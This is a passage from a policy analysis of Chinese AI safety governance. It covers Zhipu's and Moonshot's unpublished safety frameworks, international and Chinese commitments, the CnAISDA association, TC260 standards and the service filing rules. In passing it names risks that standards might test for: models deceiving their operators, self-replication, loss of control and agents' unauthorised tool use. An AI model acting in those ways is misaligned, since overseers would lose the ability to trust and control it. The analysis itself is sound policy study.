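The objection is a good reason not to treat Zhipu's F for risk assessment as proof that it runs no tests. It is a weaker defence of a company that publishes its model weights, because a hospital or bank that downloads GLM becomes responsible for running it safely and cannot use test results that only Zhipu and a regulator have seen.

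The index's grades also do not reflect GLM-5.2, Tang Jie's July letter or the August delay, because it assessed GLM-5 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Zhipu had published a hacking score for GLM-5, but it presented the score as a measure of the model's skill and did not assess the risk. The index leaves out Moonshot, and no indicator records where a company got a safety practice from, so Zhipu's grades would be the same even if a Tsinghua laboratory had designed all its tests.

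### Promises in Seoul, Beijing and Shanghai

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and other AI developers from several countries signed a promise to publish safety frameworks. Moonshot did not sign. Each framework would set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that in December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance that closely resembled the Seoul promises. The signatories' representatives revised the text at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, giving slightly more emphasis to frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was missing from this second round. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments on the safety of agents, according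 to *AI Safety in China #26*.

Zhipu has not kept its main Seoul promise, which was to publish a safety framework. According to AI Frontiers, no Chinese signatory had done so by 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Zhipu still had not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies. The list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but not Zhipu or Moonshot.

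Zhipu has since published hacking scores for GLM-5.3, and Moonshot has published the effect of removing cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. But neither company has stated in advance what result would stop a release, which a framework would have to do.

Concordia AI found that five of ten major Chinese developers had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, according to Labenz. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's much lower share for individual models, because a company counts among the five even if it published a result for only one model.

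Labenz has a plausible but incomplete explanation for the missing frameworks. People in China tend to think of setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. However, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a detailed risk management framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. If a laboratory that depends on government support can publish one, Zhipu probably could too.

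A framework would not guarantee caution either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached a dangerous level. Even so, a written threshold would have made the GLM-5.3 delay much easier to judge, because outsiders could have compared the model's scores with it.

### A national association with a Tsinghua address

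The revised commitments appeared under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain how the association was formed. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had hoped to become China's official institute. The association, which debuted in Paris in February 2025, brought leading organisations together, so the government did not have to choose one of the groups.

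Its members include the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, the state think tank that tests models. But its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where several of its best-known supporters are also based. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has warned that advanced AI could eliminate humanity if people do nothing. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, now leads a Tsinghua centre on international security.

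These people can reach China's leaders more easily than most company executives can, but the association has little power over developers and cannot require Zhipu to hand over a model before release. Its main job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes and to advise the government. It was not set up to test models, and in 2025 AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff or budget.

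Singer and colleagues suggest that the group may already have influenced Xi Jinping's thinking, but also that the government supported the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Logogram suggests that academics might still matter because they have considerable room to comment in their own fields while the leadership has not settled on a view. At the 2026 conference, Paul Triolo, Graylin's co-author, heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety could have been the researcher's own. The resemblance does not show whose advice Xi took.

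Triolo sees the association as part of a growing network of bodies with different roles. The Shanghai AI Lab builds the software and methods for testing frontier models. In Beijing, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Zeng Yi's group work more on which risks to test for and how countries could agree on standards. On this account, a Tsinghua academic is more likely to help define a dangerous capability than to test an unreleased GLM model for it.

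Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Lab can demand access to Zhipu's or DeepSeek's models before release, or that its test results automatically affect whether regulators approve them. The lab also trains its own models, so a developer that gave it early access would be showing an unfinished product to a competitor.

### From a professor's recommendation to a developer's duty

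Regulators do have power over developers, and they apply it through technical standards. The committee TC260 writes most of China's AI safety standards, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. These standards are not binding in themselves, but they gain force when officials use them to decide whether a company has obeyed a binding rule.

The main example of state regulation is the filing process for public AI services, which is based on rules from 2023. A developer first assesses the safety of its service. TC260's standard GB/T 45654-2025 describes how, and the Future of Life Institute calls the standard a de facto compliance benchmark. Provincial officials then review the service, followed by national officials, and the Cyberspace Administration keeps a public register of the services it has approved. Across China's digital laws, penalties for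 companies include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of a service and removal from app stores.

This system can change release decisions. Labenz reports that for about six months in 2023, Chinese companies had chatbots ready but could not launch them while officials wrote the rules. Some companies now speak to regulators weekly or even daily. No professor's personal tie to Zhipu or Moonshot is known to have had a comparable effect.

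Academics can try to influence such rules, and the best provision to trace is one on human control. In 2021 an advisory committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, published ethical norms for AI that called for it to always remain under human control. Singer and colleagues treat this as the first time that worries about catastrophic risk appeared prominently in Chinese policy. However, the norms were guidance, and developers faced no penalty for ignoring them.

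TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, contains a similar idea. It recommends that developers regularly test their models for a potential loss of control, and it warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But this framework is also guidance, and there is no public record that its drafters took the idea from Xue's committee. By then the same concern was common in international statements, some of which Xue had signed.

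The recommendation would become a duty only if a standard described the test and a binding rule made officials check the result. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed Chinese regulation in mid-2026, it found no binding national rule, and no national standard of any kind, that explicitly covered frontier risks or set out how to assess them. Tsinghua's influence can therefore be traced to official guidance, but not to an obligation on Zhipu or Moonshot.

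One article of a draft standard from Shanghai lists dangerous capabilities that include help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. But a later article on what evaluators must examine concentrates on cyberattacks, such as writing malicious code and phishing emails. A developer could follow that later article closely without learning whether its model would deceive its operators.

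University researchers do not control the next stage either. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chairman, Zhou Bowen, is a professor but chairs the group as director of the Shanghai AI Lab, and all four vice-chairmen come from state bodies. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called on China to anticipate frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. That is encouraging for academics who share his concern, but they still have to persuade the police researchers and security officials on the committee.

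### Wider reach, slower action

A professor can affect more companies by getting a new test into the filing process than by persuading Zhipu to run it, because the filing requirements apply to every company with a public AI service in China, including Moonshot and DeepSeek. The rule would also remain in force if the professor fell out with Zhipu's founders or if the founders left.

State rules take much longer to affect testing than a researcher's direct tie to a developer. Xue's committee called for human control in 2021, but five years later China still had no national standard for testing it. A chief scientist can decide in an afternoon to run two more weeks of tests. When a model unexpectedly becomes good at hacking, as GLM-5.3 did, new rules would come too late to help before that model's release, but a direct tie could work in time.

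Regulation also works best on risks that the government already cares about. Graylin found that the authorities still concentrate on keeping AI-generated content within state rules. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study that found technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Academics who want better tests for deception are therefore working through a system whose officials have years of experience checking answers on political topics such as Taiwan.

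Another limit of the filing rules is that they apply to services, such as a public chatbot, and not to models themselves, including those released with open weights. Labenz repeatedly heard the reasonable defence that ordinary people cannot run a model with trillions of parameters at home, so most will use it through a business that regulators can inspect. He thinks Chinese officials could also remove a dangerous model from use in China by pressuring cloud companies. They could not do this abroad, where a company's own decision to withhold the weights would protect people far more than a rule about Chinese chatbots.

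### Signs of a shift towards loss of control

Officials are paying more attention to what AI systems do, as well as what they write. TC260 made agent safety one of its six priorities for 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a later report that proposes eight new standards for agents, six of them within one to two years. The report deals mainly with practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also includes limits on how independently an agent may act and ways for people to intervene, which would help control a misbehaving agent.

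Legal scholars in a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences are also revising their proposal for a national AI law. In early 2026 they called for developers to monitor and reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law made a similar argument, which state media circulated widely. The government has not committed to a single AI law, so these proposals may never become law. They still show university researchers trying to create the kind of duty that the 2021 norms lacked.

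Other evidence suggests slower change. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control as a risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. TC260 published guidelines for AI emergencies in September 2025 that did not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Most of the change since then has been in plans, drafts and test designs, which require little of developers until officials enforce them.

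On 29 June 2026, a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for better systems for testing and certifying AI. Trivium China, in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), interprets this as preparation for controlling which models companies may release. Such a system could give testers a legal right, which they now lack, to examine a model before its public release.

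Beijing would need testers with the skill to examine a frontier model and no stake in its sales. In July Tsinghua's College of AI, which Yao leads, opened an AI safety research hub that aims to match the best foreign centres. With legal access, researchers there could examine GLM or Kimi without needing a favour from the founders. Tsinghua would be an obvious candidate, but it owns part of Zhipu, which is a good reason to give the work to someone else. The Shanghai AI Lab also has a conflict of interest, because it builds competing models.
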